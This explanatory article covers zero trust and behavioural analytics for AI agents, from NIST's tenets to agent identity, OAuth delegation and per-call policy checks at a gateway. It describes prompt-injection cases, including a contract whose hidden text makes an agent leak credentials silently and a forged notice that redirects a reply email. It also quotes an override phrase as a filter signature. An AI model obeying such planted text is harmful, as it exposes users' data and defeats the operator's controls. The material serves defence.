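# Zero Trust and Behavioural Analytics for AI Systems: Access Control and Anomaly Detection for Model Traffic

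## What zero trust and behavioural analytics mean, and what AI traffic consists of

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system authenticates and authorises every request, whichever network it comes from. Authenticating a request means establishing who or what sent it, and authorising it means deciding whether that sender may have what it asks for. In behavioural analytics, a companion technique, software learns the usual activity of each user and program and scores departures from it. Organisations developed both techniques for employees, laptops and servers, and now also apply them to AI systems. AI traffic consists of text sent to language models, the models' replies, and the actions programs take based on those replies.

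### Zero trust

The older approach protected a company network with a firewall at its edge. Anyone who had passed the firewall could reach a broad collection of files and services inside, so an attacker who got through once could move from machine to machine unhindered. The usual reference for the alternative, zero trust, is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It traces the idea through the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a request based on its network location, and credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester.

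NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" uses an airport to illustrate the problem of implicit trust. Every passenger passes one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it, including staff and crew, is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource being protected, to shrink the area where trust is assumed. The paper formally defines zero trust in terms of "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs.

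Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which in plain words come to this:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. Employees' own devices may count too, if they can reach company systems.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from inside the office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job. Access to one resource does not open another.
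4. A dynamic policy settles each request. It can take in the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time, the place, and how far the behaviour departs from earlier patterns.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and programs and trusts none of them inherently. An unpatched laptop may get less access, or none.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access and can recur during it, for instance when the user asks for something new or starts to behave oddly.
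7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its security.

The paper calls this an ideal that a given deployment may not fully reach. Its wording is also loose in a way that matters more for AI than it did for office work. The definition refers to requests, but the third tenet refers to sessions and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". This makes little difference for a clerk who opens a database. For a program that makes hundreds of calls in a session, checking once at the start is very different from checking every call. The tenets cover work within an organisation or with its partners. They exclude anonymous and consumer-facing business, since a company cannot impose its internal policies on the general public.

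Three components control access under zero trust. The policy engine uses the request, the organisation's rules and information from sources such as device inventories and activity logs to grant, deny or revoke access, and it logs the outcome. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the path to the resource and issuing any credential the session needs. Together, the engine and administrator form the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits in the path between requester and resource, where it enables, monitors and eventually ends the connection.

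For example, when a staff member with a company laptop wants to use the human-resources database, software on the laptop sends a request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the engine. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database before any data flows. The channel closes when the work ends, or earlier if the administrator cuts it off after a security event. An enforcement point can apply policy only to traffic that passes through it, so its placement matters a good deal.

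Many summaries of zero trust use the slogan "verify explicitly, use least privilege, assume breach". The wording is Microsoft's, though people often credit it to NIST. In a blog post of 23 October, Microsoft (2019) described a model that assumes breach, explicitly verifies activities and employs least-privilege access, and its *Introduction to Zero Trust* presents the three as the principles of its own approach. NIST's publication of August 2020 contains the phrase "least privilege" but not the other two. It does contain their substance, since it tells readers to suppose that an attacker is already present. Microsoft did not necessarily have the ideas first, because NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2019), a public draft that the agency later replaced, came out a month before the blog post.

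Microsoft has since applied the slogan to AI. In *New tools and guidance*, announced in March 2026, it asks organisations to continuously evaluate both the identity and the behaviour of AI agents, and to allow access to models, prompts, plugins and data sources only as the work requires.

### What AI traffic consists of

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. One request to the model and its response make up a model call. On its own, the model cannot open a database or send an email. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take such actions. The tools are functions that the developer lists along with the prompt. When the model's response contains a structured request to run one of them (a tool call), the program around the model runs the function and includes the output (the tool result) in the next model call. The loop ends when the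 model responds without a tool call. All the model calls and tool calls in one run of a task make up a session.

For example, an online shop might have an AI customer-support agent with tools to read a support ticket, look up an order and send an email. When a customer writes to ask about a late parcel, the ticketing system starts the agent.

| No. | Event | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | The shop's standing instructions, the list of tools, and the task of handling ticket 7731 |
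| 2 | Model call 1 | In: the prompt. Out: a request to read ticket 7731 |
| 3 | Tool call 1 | `read_ticket(7731)` |
| 4 | Tool result 1 | The customer's message: order 48213 is a week late, where is it? |
| 5 | Model call 2 | In: everything so far. Out: a request to look up order 48213 |
| 6 | Tool call 2 | `look_up_order(48213)` |
| 7 | Tool result 2 | Name, address and items; parcel at the courier's depot, delivery due Friday |
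| 8 | Model call 3 | In: everything so far. Out: a request to send an email, with the text |
| 9 | Tool call 3 | `send_email(customer's address, text)` |
| 10 | Tool result 3 | The mail server's confirmation |
| 11 | Model call 4 | In: everything so far. Out: a closing note and no tool call, which ends the session |

A model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole history again each time. In the last call, the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order record together as text.

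The shop could write the connection to each tool by hand, but many developers instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol that lets agents find and call external tools and data sources. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, the security practitioner Ismael Valenzuela describes MCP as becoming the dominant standard for this purpose. With any protocol, the operator can route the traffic through a gateway, which is a proxy where software can check and log model calls or tool calls.

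Valenzuela puts NIST's enforcement point between the agent and its tools, and wants every action authenticated and authorised. In the shop, the agent is then the requester, and the ticket system, the order database and the mail server are the resources. A policy might say that the agent may look up an order only if it belongs to the customer who wrote the open ticket. The gateway's position matters, as it did with the laptop. A gateway in front of the tools handles rows 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 of the table, but the shop's standing instructions never pass through it. A gateway in front of the model carries all the text but is not between the agent's program and the order database.

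Some researchers extend zero-trust checks from the requester to the text itself. In *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, a survey of systems in which several language models cooperate, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose treating each user input and model output as potentially malicious and validating it before anything acts on it. They also apply least privilege to the choice of model, so that a request goes to a model with no more capability than the request needs. This reading of zero trust is much wider than NIST's, whose tenets concern who is asking and in what circumstances.

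### Behavioural analytics

The fourth tenet already allows access decisions to take past behaviour into account, and Rose and colleagues illustrate why they should. Suppose an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and one day opens more than 100. A check that treats each request separately will pass all of them, because the employee is allowed to open any record. Only a check that keeps some history can raise an alert. Rose and colleagues call this kind of check contextual and recommend it where the infrastructure allows, though it requires storing recent activity for every user and program.

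Behavioural analytics software continuously collects events and attributes each one to an entity, such as a person, a server or an account. It learns each entity's baseline, a statistical description of its normal activity. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from the baseline and how risky it is, and raises an alert if the score is high enough. The security industry calls this user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* says the analyst firm Gartner coined the term in 2015, and explains that the word "entity" reflects the method's extension from tracking only people to tracking machines as well.

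In IBM's examples, a few failed logins in a short time get a low score, and a user who plugs in several USB drives while downloading unusual material gets a higher one. Low-scoring alerts are kept because several together may reveal a slow attack. IBM recommends the technique especially against malicious insiders and thieves with stolen passwords, whose credentials are valid. IBM sells security software and its explainer gives no detection rates, so the explainer is more useful for understanding the method's purpose than for judging how well it works.

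For the shop, a baseline might record that the agent makes one or two order lookups per ticket and sends one email per session, to the address on the ticket. A session with sixty lookups would stand out. Valenzuela recommends profiling agents in much this way, by volume, timing, destinations and the order of their calls. But he says agents are harder to profile than employees, who keep regular hours, or ordinary automated accounts, which usually perform one function through a small set of calls. An agent runs around the clock and adapts what it does to the task, so its normal behaviour varies more and an attack can more easily look normal.

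The ticket shows how behavioural analytics differs from other detectors it is easily confused with. A signature or rule matches a known bad pattern, such as the words "ignore your previous instructions" or an email address used in earlier frauds. It is predictable and takes little computing power, but an attacker can often get round it by rewording. A content classifier is a model that would read the customer's message and estimate how likely it is to contain an attack. Behavioural analytics looks for unusual activity instead of judging the wording, so it would flag the sixty lookups even if the message looked harmless and nobody had ever recorded the trick behind it. However, harmless activity also scores highly when it is unusual. For example, a courier strike could treble the shop's lookups on a Monday morning.

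A baseline also differs from a policy. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for securing agents on shared supercomputers, stresses that a constraint defines what the operator allows, regardless of what an attack looks like. Somebody writes a constraint in advance, such as "no more than three lookups per ticket", whereas software learns a baseline, such as "usually one or two", from the record.

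### Valid credentials, someone else's instructions

Rose and colleagues conceded in 2020 that an attacker with valid credentials may still access anything the account is allowed to access. They also described a theoretical risk that an attacker able to interact with a software agent that administers security systems might trick it into performing a task the attacker was not authorised to perform.

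Prompt injection is the use of text, often hidden in a document or web page, to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form, and language models, as Li and colleagues put it, do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile content embedded in data. On a supercomputer, they expect to find such text in the header of a scientific image file, in a temporary directory that several users share, or in the output of a compromised tool. Valenzuela describes an office case in which an agent has to summarise a vendor's contract. Invisible text in the contract tells the agent to collect every credential it can see, post them to a web address and say nothing, and the user receives a summary with no sign of the attack.

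Identity checks are little help, because nobody has stolen or forged an identity. Li and colleagues distinguish this "hijacked authorized agent" from a rogue agent, which authentication keeps out, and from an agent that tries to exceed its permissions, which authorisation blocks. The hijacked agent already has every permission it needs. They argue that behavioural analytics also fails, because the agent's activity stays broadly consistent with its role. Rose and colleagues were more hopeful and thought a contextual check could help even against an attacker whose requests stay close to normal. But neither of their examples is close to normal: a hundred records instead of thirty, and an accountant logging in from an unfamiliar place in the middle of the night.

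How far the two sides disagree depends on the attack. Suppose the customer in ticket 7731 has pasted in a fake delivery notice she received, which contains a hidden paragraph. In one version, the paragraph tells the agent to look up sixty other orders and email the details to an outside address. A policy that limited lookups to the customer's own orders would block these lookups. Without such a policy, the number of lookups alone would stand out from the baseline.

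In another version, the paragraph contains only an instruction to send the reply about order 48213 to a different email address. The session then has the same four model calls and three tool calls, in the same order and under the same valid credentials. The shop could allow email only to the address on file, but that would also block replies to customers who have changed theirs. Without that restriction, the gateway can confirm that the support agent sent the email, but not whether the new address came from the customer or from whoever wrote the notice.

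## Identities and credentials for agents

A gateway has to know which program is calling, and on whose behalf, before it can apply a policy to the shop's support agent. Many deployments give it only part of this information. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a setup in which agents and tools log in with a fixed name and secret, no user identity passes between them, and some tools rely on a shared token with broad access. Most of the remedies come from cloud computing, where programs have for years had to identify themselves to one another without a person typing a password.

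### Identifying the running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. For the support agent, the process would go like this:

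1. Each of the shop's machines runs a small SPIRE helper process. The helper first proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The support agent's program starts and asks the helper for an identity, over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end. It gathers facts about that process, such as the account it runs under and the container image (the packaged copy of the program) it came from.
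4. The helper compares these facts with a list that the shop's administrators registered beforehand. Suppose they match the entry for `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`.
5. The SPIRE server signs a certificate that ties this name to a public key, and the program holds the matching private key. The certificate commonly lasts about an hour, and the helper fetches a new one before the old one expires.

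Checking evidence about a machine or program in this way is called attestation. It establishes which software is running, but not what text the model has read. After the support agent reads the fake delivery notice in ticket 7731, its container image is unchanged, so the helper will renew the agent's certificate as usual. Attestation may also miss the agent's standing instructions, if the program loads them from a database at start-up, and the model, if it runs on another company's servers.

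Booth and colleagues ask which metadata an agent's identity must include and whether the identity should stay fixed or change with the task, but they leave both questions open. A separate identity for each task would let the shop tell sessions apart, but a new identity has no history to compare its behaviour with.

### What the agent may do, and for whom

The certificate identifies the support agent but gives it no rights. The agent needs an access token for those, issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service, often on a person's behalf. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP already uses OAuth as its main method for authorising agents.

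Suppose the customer was logged in to the shop's website when she wrote ticket 7731, and the ticketing system passes a token from that login to the agent. The agent's program sends her token and its own SPIFFE identity to the shop's authorisation server, which checks both and issues a new token for the order database. The new token is a list of named fields with the server's signature, in a format called JSON Web Token. Its main fields might be these:

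| Field | Value for the support agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Customer 5512 | On whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` | `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent` | Which program is acting |
| `aud` | The order database | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `orders:read` | What the agent may do there |
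| `iat`, `exp` | 10:00 and 10:05 | When the token starts and stops working |
| `jti` | A unique number | Lets logs refer to this token |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Ties the token to a key |

The database checks the signature and the expiry time, and refuses the request if `aud` names another service or the scope does not cover the request. The token will not work at the mail server, so the agent needs a second token there, with a scope such as `email:send`. The database can also use the `sub` field to ensure that the agent looks up only the customer's own orders.

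A scope such as `orders:read` is coarse because it covers every order the customer has placed. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension of OAuth, lets the program request a more exact permission in structured form, such as reading only order 48213.

### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it from a log can use it until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, binds the token to a pair of keys that the agent's program creates. The program signs its token request with the private key, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token's `cnf` field.

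With every later request, the program sends the token and a short signed proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a number the program uses only once, and a hash of the token. The database checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid proof.

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes keeping the private key in the harness, the conventional program that surrounds the model and runs its tools, so that the model never receives the key as text. An attacker who hides a request for credentials in a document, as in Valenzuela's vendor contract, would then get at most a token that they cannot use.

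A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain an email's recipient and text. Unless special hardware protects the key, an attacker who can run code on the agent's machine may also be able to copy it or have the program sign requests for him. DPoP is also optional. In August 2025, the identity company Hellō pointed out that MCP did not require DPoP, which left MCP's access tokens as bearer tokens.

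### Delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

The shop might have the support agent pass delivery questions to a sub-agent that only tracks parcels. The customer's request then passes through two programs before it reaches the tracking service. If the support agent shared its token with the sub-agent, the sub-agent could read all the customer's orders, and the log would show only the support agent.

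OAuth token exchange is meant to prevent this. A program hands the authorisation server the token it received, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token for the next step. The support agent got its token in this way, and the sub-agent can do the same:

| Holder | `sub` | `act` | Rights | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer 5512 | None | Read, change and cancel all her orders | 1 hour |
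| Support agent | Customer 5512 | Support agent | Read all her orders | 5 minutes |
| Sub-agent | Customer 5512 | Sub-agent, with the support agent nested inside | Read the delivery status of order 48213 | 1 minute |

The `sub` field identifies the customer throughout, while the `act` field grows to record the delegation chain. If the server left out `act`, the last token would look as though the customer had made the request herself.

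Transaction Tokens, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, addresses the same problem inside one organisation's systems. When a request arrives, a token service replaces the incoming access token with a short-lived one that records the user, a transaction number and the details of the request. Each program that handles the request passes this token on, and none can alter it without invalidating its signature. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes the aim as carrying the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that rights shrink with each delegation.

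Developers disagree about how much of this machinery they need. MCP's security guidance forbids a server to accept a token from an agent and pass it unchanged to the next service. In *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) objects that gateways from Amazon, Google and Microsoft do this after checking the token's issuer, audience and expiry, and calls the pattern an industry standard. The pattern is simpler, but the token has the same rights at the last hop as at the first and carries no record of which programs handled it. This matters more for an agent that decides what to request next than for a gateway that only forwards traffic.

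The token exchange standard lets the server grant fewer rights at each hop but does not require it to, so the reduction shown in the table depends on the shop's policy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a stricter design in which permissions can only narrow. Each hop adds a signed record of who authorised whom, when and with what scope, and any service can verify the whole chain without contacting a central registry.

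Under the standard, services should also base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the support agent reads a malicious ticket and passes the instructions on, the tracking service can see the support agent's name in the token but should not refuse the request for that reason. NHI Management Group's *nist ai agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* makes the broader point that identity, accountability and scope can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B invokes C.

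Revocation is also slow to take effect further down the chain. If the shop withdraws the support agent's access, a token that the sub-agent already holds usually works until it expires, because the tracking service can check the signature without contacting the authorisation server. Issuing tokens with short lifetimes limits the damage from this delay.

The hardest case is a hop to another organisation, such as the courier. Dick Hardt, who helped write OAuth 2.0 and is now developing AAuth, a protocol for agents, argues on the project's site, *Software Is Changing*, that neither SPIFFE identities nor authority extends beyond the trust domain (the systems under one administration). An emerging standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let a company's login system vouch for an employee to an outside service that already trusts it, and the service would then issue its own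 narrower token. The shop's customer has no such system to vouch for her to the courier.

### Failures in current practice

Most of the failures NIST describes in the August post are much more basic than broken delegation chains. NIST drew the list from comments on the concept paper and conversations with industry, and gives no figures for how common each practice is. It stresses that these are old identity management problems that agents make larger.

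People let agents use their passwords and logins. The records then show the person acting, and nobody can prove later whether the person or the agent made a payment or opened a health record. A company can solve this internally by giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and tying them to the person or system that operates it. The problem is harder for consumer services, since a shop may be unable to tell whether a customer or her personal agent is using her login. The FIDO standards body is looking at authenticators that would bind agents to a user's identity, but NIST says the work is at an early stage. NIST also warns about an MCP feature called elicitation, which allows the user to be asked for more input in the middle of a task. Someone could use it to ask for a password, although the protocol's own text advises against using it for sensitive information.

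Developers also equip agents with static API keys, which are fixed strings that open a service to whoever presents them. A key does not prove who is presenting it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. Developers often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs. An agent that exists for a few minutes may hold a key that works for years. Detecting a thief who uses a stolen key is a separate problem, which depends on the account's traffic. *AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* describes one developer's own system, which uses a mix of SSH keys, one shared bearer token, and names that the agents assert for themselves.

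NIST has more detailed advice on tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) came out as a draft for comment in December 2025, and on 15 September 2026 NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

Replacing keys with modern tokens does not solve the problem of broad scopes, because a company can issue a short-lived token that still grants far too much access. NIST considers this more dangerous with agents than with people. An employee with access to an old database may never look at it, while an agent with a loosely worded goal tries many routes, may pick up unexpected tools or data, and can delete a whole dataset by mistake. *agent identity standardisation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason scopes end up broad. Users normally grant OAuth consent before the agent starts,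 when nobody yet knows what the task will require, and according to the post, they end up approving everything and revoking nothing. Asking users again at each step leads them to start approving requests without reading them.

The last of these practices is running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account, which many developers do because it is convenient. The agent can reach whatever the developer can reach, including any static keys in local files, and the computer records the agent's commands as the developer's. At an October 2026 conference covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles. NIST expects local agents to persist and recommends running them inside a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container.

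### The NCCoE project

The August post belongs to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for them. Booth and colleagues opened the concept paper for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It proposes work on telling agents from humans, authorising agents, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The possible use cases are office work, security operations and software development.

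The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside an enterprise. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions, and models without tools. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, the standards under consideration include SCIM, which could create and remove agents' identities across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, a way of writing policies that can change in response to events.

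Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told an industry conference that about 650 replies had arrived, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said that NCCoE had since decided to look at consumer uses as well, and that more people wanted to extend existing standards than wanted new ones. Companies had given similar answers to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others converged on unique credentials, scoped rights and revocation at machine speed, and considered NIST's existing identity guidelines a necessary but incomplete basis.

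*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it. They call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet all ten.

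The project has not yet produced its practice guide. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis, and summarised the earlier replies. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.) Organisations deploying agents today have the list of bad practices and the tenets, but no tested NIST design to copy.

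### Impossible or only tedious

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (27 May 2026) announces a guide for companies that sets out three tiers of controls and eight phases of implementation. It concedes that traditional access controls will not prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

The guide's most widely discussed idea is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* (Hardt, 2026) explains that rate limits, extra network hops and codes sent by text message work by adding friction, which does little against automated attackers that can keep trying indefinitely at almost no cost per attempt. The guide therefore favours controls that remove a capability altogether, for example by leaving no network path for an attacker to use.

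Hardt accepts the test and argues that the guide's own baseline, a short-lived, narrowly scoped bearer token, fails it. A stolen token still works until it expires, so a short life makes theft tedious but not impossible. He argues that theft becomes impossible when the agent signs each request with a private key that cannot leave its machine. He notes that the guide reserves credentials of this kind for its higher tiers and does not mention DPoP, token exchange or RAR. The LessWrong post reports that the guide also omits workload identity federation, which lets a program exchange an attested identity for temporary access instead of storing a key. Anthropic supports this technique and documents it elsewhere. Hardt has an interest in the outcome, since AAuth is built on signed requests, but his argument applies equally to DPoP, which is already an OAuth standard.

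*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a review that criticises the guide for its lack of sources and its history of zero trust, questions the premise about attackers' costs. It points out that attackers who use AI agents have to pay for the models' output and have limited budgets. The review responds to the guide rather than to Hardt, and it grants that the premise is "probably true enough" for now. Cost matters for controls that force an attacker to try repeatedly, such as rate limits, but it does little to protect a bearer token, because a thief who finds a valid one needs only one attempt. A better argument for short token lifetimes is that most tokens in an old log or a leaked file will have expired by the time anyone finds them.

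Hardt's alternative also prevents only one attack, the use of a stolen credential somewhere else. If hidden text causes the support agent to send an email, the harness still signs that request with the protected key. His second criticism of the guide comes closer to addressing this problem. He says the guide grants an agent the use of a tool and checks the details of each call only to filter out bad input, when the organisation should be authorising those details. He contrasts access to a payments tool with permission to move at most $3,000 to a named payee, once, before Friday. Under the second arrangement, an injected instruction to pay somebody else would fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

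### What identity establishes about an action

With these pieces in place, the shop's log can record that the support agent acted for customer 5512. Under a shared login, it would have recorded only the customer. The shop can also cut off one misbehaving agent without locking out staff or other programs, though the cutoff may not take effect until the agent's outstanding tokens expire. A hijacked agent can reach only one customer's orders instead of the whole database.

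An agent's identity is not evidence of its intent. The version of ticket 7731 that only changes the reply address would pass every identity check, because the customer, the agent, the scope and the signature are all correct. Hardt notes on the AAuth site that a permission such as `mail.read` looks the same whether the agent is summarising a mailbox or copying all of it. Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity company, said at the conference where Galluzzo spoke that an agent can show that it holds a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what it specifically intends. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes an agent that drifts from its operator's wishes as indistinguishable from an insider attack. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, because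 hidden text that redirects the agent can also shape its explanation.

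## Checking each model call and tool call against policy

A token shows which agent is calling, for which customer and with what scope, but not whether the agent should make a particular call with those arguments at that point in the session. That requires a separate decision on every call, which a gateway can then enforce.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommend such checks in joint guidance that the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian copy, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), contains an invented case close to the shop's. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and fetches account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An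 attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on its cached authorisation and calls account-management functions that should have needed a new check each time. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies' advice on privileges is meant to prevent this. An organisation should apply least privilege and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. A central policy decision point should verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent runs. For high-impact actions, the agencies want the system to issue credentials just in time, only when the agent needs them, and to require a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Agents must not change their own privileges, and may delegate them only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

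The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would exclude the shop's support agent, which handles names and home addresses. But much of the document covers approvals and safeguards for high-impact actions, so it was evidently written in the expectation that organisations will use agents for riskier tasks than it advises.

### One call through the gateway

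In one version of ticket 7731, the forged delivery notice contains an instruction for the agent to reply to a different email address. The agent has read the ticket and looked up order 48213, and now tries to send its reply.

1. The agent's program sends the gateway a `send_email` call with the new address and the text as arguments, along with its token for the mail server. The gateway checks the token and confirms that the arguments have the right format.
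2. The gateway passes the caller, the tool and the arguments to the policy decision point. NIST points to AuthZen, a specification that gives such exchanges a standard interface.
3. The decision point gathers the facts it needs, which access-control engineers call attributes. It takes the customer number from the token, the ticket's author from the ticket system, the address on file from the customer records, and the number of emails so far from the gateway's own count. It takes nothing on the agent's word.
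4. It evaluates the rule for `send_email`, which requires the recipient to match the address on file. The two differ.
5. It returns an outcome, which the gateway carries out.
6. The gateway writes a log entry.

The shop has a choice of outcomes for a call that fails the rule. The gateway can deny it and return an error to the agent as the tool result. It can rewrite the call by substituting the address on file, and should then tell the agent where the email really went. Or it can hold the call until a member of staff decides. Had the addresses matched, it would simply have allowed the call. For a denial, the log entry might look like this:

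```
time       10:02:41
session    ticket 7731
agent      support-agent, for customer 5512
call       send_email(to: new address, text: 412 characters)
compared   recipient with address on file: different
rule       3, policy version 18
outcome    denied
```

The entry records the rule and the policy version so that the shop can explain the denial even if it later changes its policy. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase such an entry.

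### What a check can decide at four points

The gateway in this example checks a tool call, but software can also check the prompt, the content that tools bring into the model's context, and the final output. At each point, ordinary code can answer some questions exactly and give the same answer every time, but software can only estimate the answers to others.

| Checkpoint | Code can decide exactly | Software can only guess |
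|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who is calling, which model and tools the call includes, whether the standing instructions match the approved copy | Whether the request is an attempt to misuse the model |
| Retrieved content | Which tool or site it came from, its size and file type, whether it contains invisible characters | Whether a passage is an instruction aimed at the model |
| Tool call | The tool, the recipient, the amount, the time, the number of earlier calls | Why the agent is making the call, and what the free text in an email gives away |
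| Output | Whether it contains a known secret or another customer's order number, and where its links lead | Whether it is true, or discloses private facts in other words |

An exact answer can still be wrong for the business, as when a customer really has changed her address. But the shop can predict and test that answer in advance.

Prompt filters, which belong in the right-hand column, are classifiers that score prompts or retrieved documents and block those above a threshold the operator chooses. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. It reports that all three were ineffective, with high rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and suggests that they work mainly on text like their training data. The paper proposes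 a competing defence, so Shi, He and colleagues had some interest in this result. Other researchers have also defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the filter they faced.

The Five Eyes agencies still recommend filters but describe input controls as a partial remedy. A filter can be useful if its score does not decide access by itself. For instance, the shop could send any refund request to a member of staff for review if the filter gives the ticket a high score. An attack that gets past the filter would still have to satisfy the rules on the tool call.

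### A policy for the support agent

Suppose the shop has given the agent a fourth tool, which issues refunds. A short policy that denies everything it does not expressly allow could read:

```
1  allow  read_ticket     if ticket is the one assigned to this session
2  allow  look_up_order   if order belongs to the ticket's author
                          and lookups so far < 3
3  allow  send_email      if recipient = author's address on file
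                          and emails so far < 1
4  allow  issue_refund    if order belongs to the ticket's author
                          and order has no earlier refund
                          and amount <= price paid
                          and amount <= $50
5  ask    issue_refund    if as rule 4, but amount is over $50
                          and no more than $200
6  deny   every call      if the session began over 10 minutes ago
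7  deny   everything else
```

Rule 6 overrides any rule whose outcome is "allow" or "ask". Rule 7 covers tools nobody thought about when writing the policy, including any that a supplier adds later.

A shop could try to express these limits through roles, which attach permissions to a job. It would create a support-agent role and give it the four tools. Roles are easy to read and audit, but they would cover only the tool names in this policy. The shop would need a separate role and tool for small refunds to enforce the refund cap, and a role for each customer to keep the agent to that customer's orders.

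The policy above is attribute-based, so its rules compare facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' invented cases, an agent that installs security patches has write access across a company's file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. A check on the agent's role alone would allow the request, but a rule that also checked the user's group could stop it. Attribute-based rules need every attribute to be correct and current. If the customer records are out of date, rule 3 will send the reply to an old address.

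Relationship-based rules grant access when a chain of stored links connects a person to an object. For example, order 48213 belongs to customer 5512, who wrote ticket 7731, which the ticket system assigned to this session. For a single customer, this gives the same result as rule 2. The approach is more useful for business accounts, where any of a firm's twelve buyers may ask about its orders. When a thirteenth buyer joins, the shop adds one link without changing the rules. Links are poorly suited to expressing limits such as "no more than $50" or "within ten minutes", so a system may need both kinds of rule.

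### Agyn, a platform built on such rules

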